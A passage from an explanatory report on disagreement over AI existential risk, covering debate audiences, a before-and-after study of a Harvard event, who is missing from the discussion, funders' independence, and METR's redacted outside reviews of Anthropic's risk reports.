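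The groups nearly agreed on the last row of the table, which covers a thousand years and a broader range of "severe harm": extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to very low levels. Many of the sceptics also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 25% chance of disaster and a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still agree that something should be done.

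Such stubbornness is common in other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

#### Audiences

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, at a Munk Debate in Canada. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start and 33% opposed it. Although 92% had said they might change their minds, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% did. The technology blog Global Nerdy reported that LeCun and Mitchell gained 4% and so won.

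Neither figure is reliable enough to matter much. The voting system failed at the end, and some people may never have sent in a second vote. People who switched in opposite directions also cancel out in the totals. The motion didn't specify a probability, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both have voted for it.

A Harvard audience changed its views more in March 2026, after a short talk by Soares and a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men co-wrote, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates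 and none raised them.

The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The result suggests that newcomers are easy to influence, but it doesn't show that they weighed the arguments well.

#### Changes in public

Several prominent people have changed their positions since 2023, mostly in response to events. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT he had thought abilities like its were decades away. Amodei, also responding to events, went from rejecting a pause to proposing pacing. Mowshowitz reports that METR's November findings led many people to expect faster progress. He thinks they should have believed the labs' employees earlier, but it is reasonable to wait for an outside measurement before changing one's mind.

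### Who is missing?

Most of the debate takes place in a few rich countries. More than 30 countries nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the United Nations has 193 members, so most governments nominated nobody. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the discussion looks different from the global South. It accepts that people should not entirely play down existential risks, but asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries treat them as the most important. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation was already doing damage before the current generation of chatbots. More participants from the global South would probably change both how people rank the risks and which remedies they discuss.

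Some kinds of expertise are also scarce. Herbert Lin of Stanford, who sits on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' security board, told CNN that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. Someone who can train a model doesn't necessarily know how a pathogen spreads or how a missile crew checks its orders. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, has complained about how journalists decide who counts as an expert. There is a gap on the technical side too, since most of the AI researchers who answered Field's questions barely knew one of the central arguments for worrying about AI.

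The sceptics' case is also less developed than it should be. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics of the extinction argument had made their case mainly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and that hardly any scholarly work developed it rigorously. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written a long and careful essay, but many of the best-known objections still exist only as a few sentences in an interview, which makes them hard to test.

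Independence is another problem, and not only at the labs. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety work, funded the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. It was also the main funder of the newsletter Transformer in 2025. Soares was the speaker at the Harvard event and co-wrote the study about it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but the companies give it free access to their models. A sceptic could reasonably ask for more studies by people with no stake in the answer, though few such people have shown much interest in doing them.

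### What outsiders cannot see

Even well-informed outsiders lack much of the evidence, because the labs hold it. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites Dean Ball and the AI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who warn that governments cannot regulate in a deliberate way if even experts have no idea what companies are building.

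Outside review has exposed weak arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined part of a risk report Anthropic wrote in February and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff use AI. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

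METR's later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows the limits of this kind of review. Between mid-August and late October, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed employees, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

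Readers can therefore see where evidence is hidden but cannot assess it themselves. This matters more than usual because METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially valuable.

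The safety argument is plausible, but it would let a company hide the most important evidence when its research was most dangerous. Secrecy on this scale is also avoidable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators said they had left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted an omission.

Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 to compare a draft risk report with internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review described the draft as largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review suggested publishing a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published the criticism, but the public still can't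 judge the incident.

Access has improved since METR began its November study. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had laptops, office space and access much like that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without approval, and that Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. The November study was a separate project with broader rights to redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

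The new rules do not settle whether an explanation of Anthropic's speed-up would count as a detail of its models. If it does, the next report could have similar gaps. Congressional committees could demand the missing evidence and read it in private. This would let a second group of experts check METR's conclusions without revealing the evidence to rival labs.
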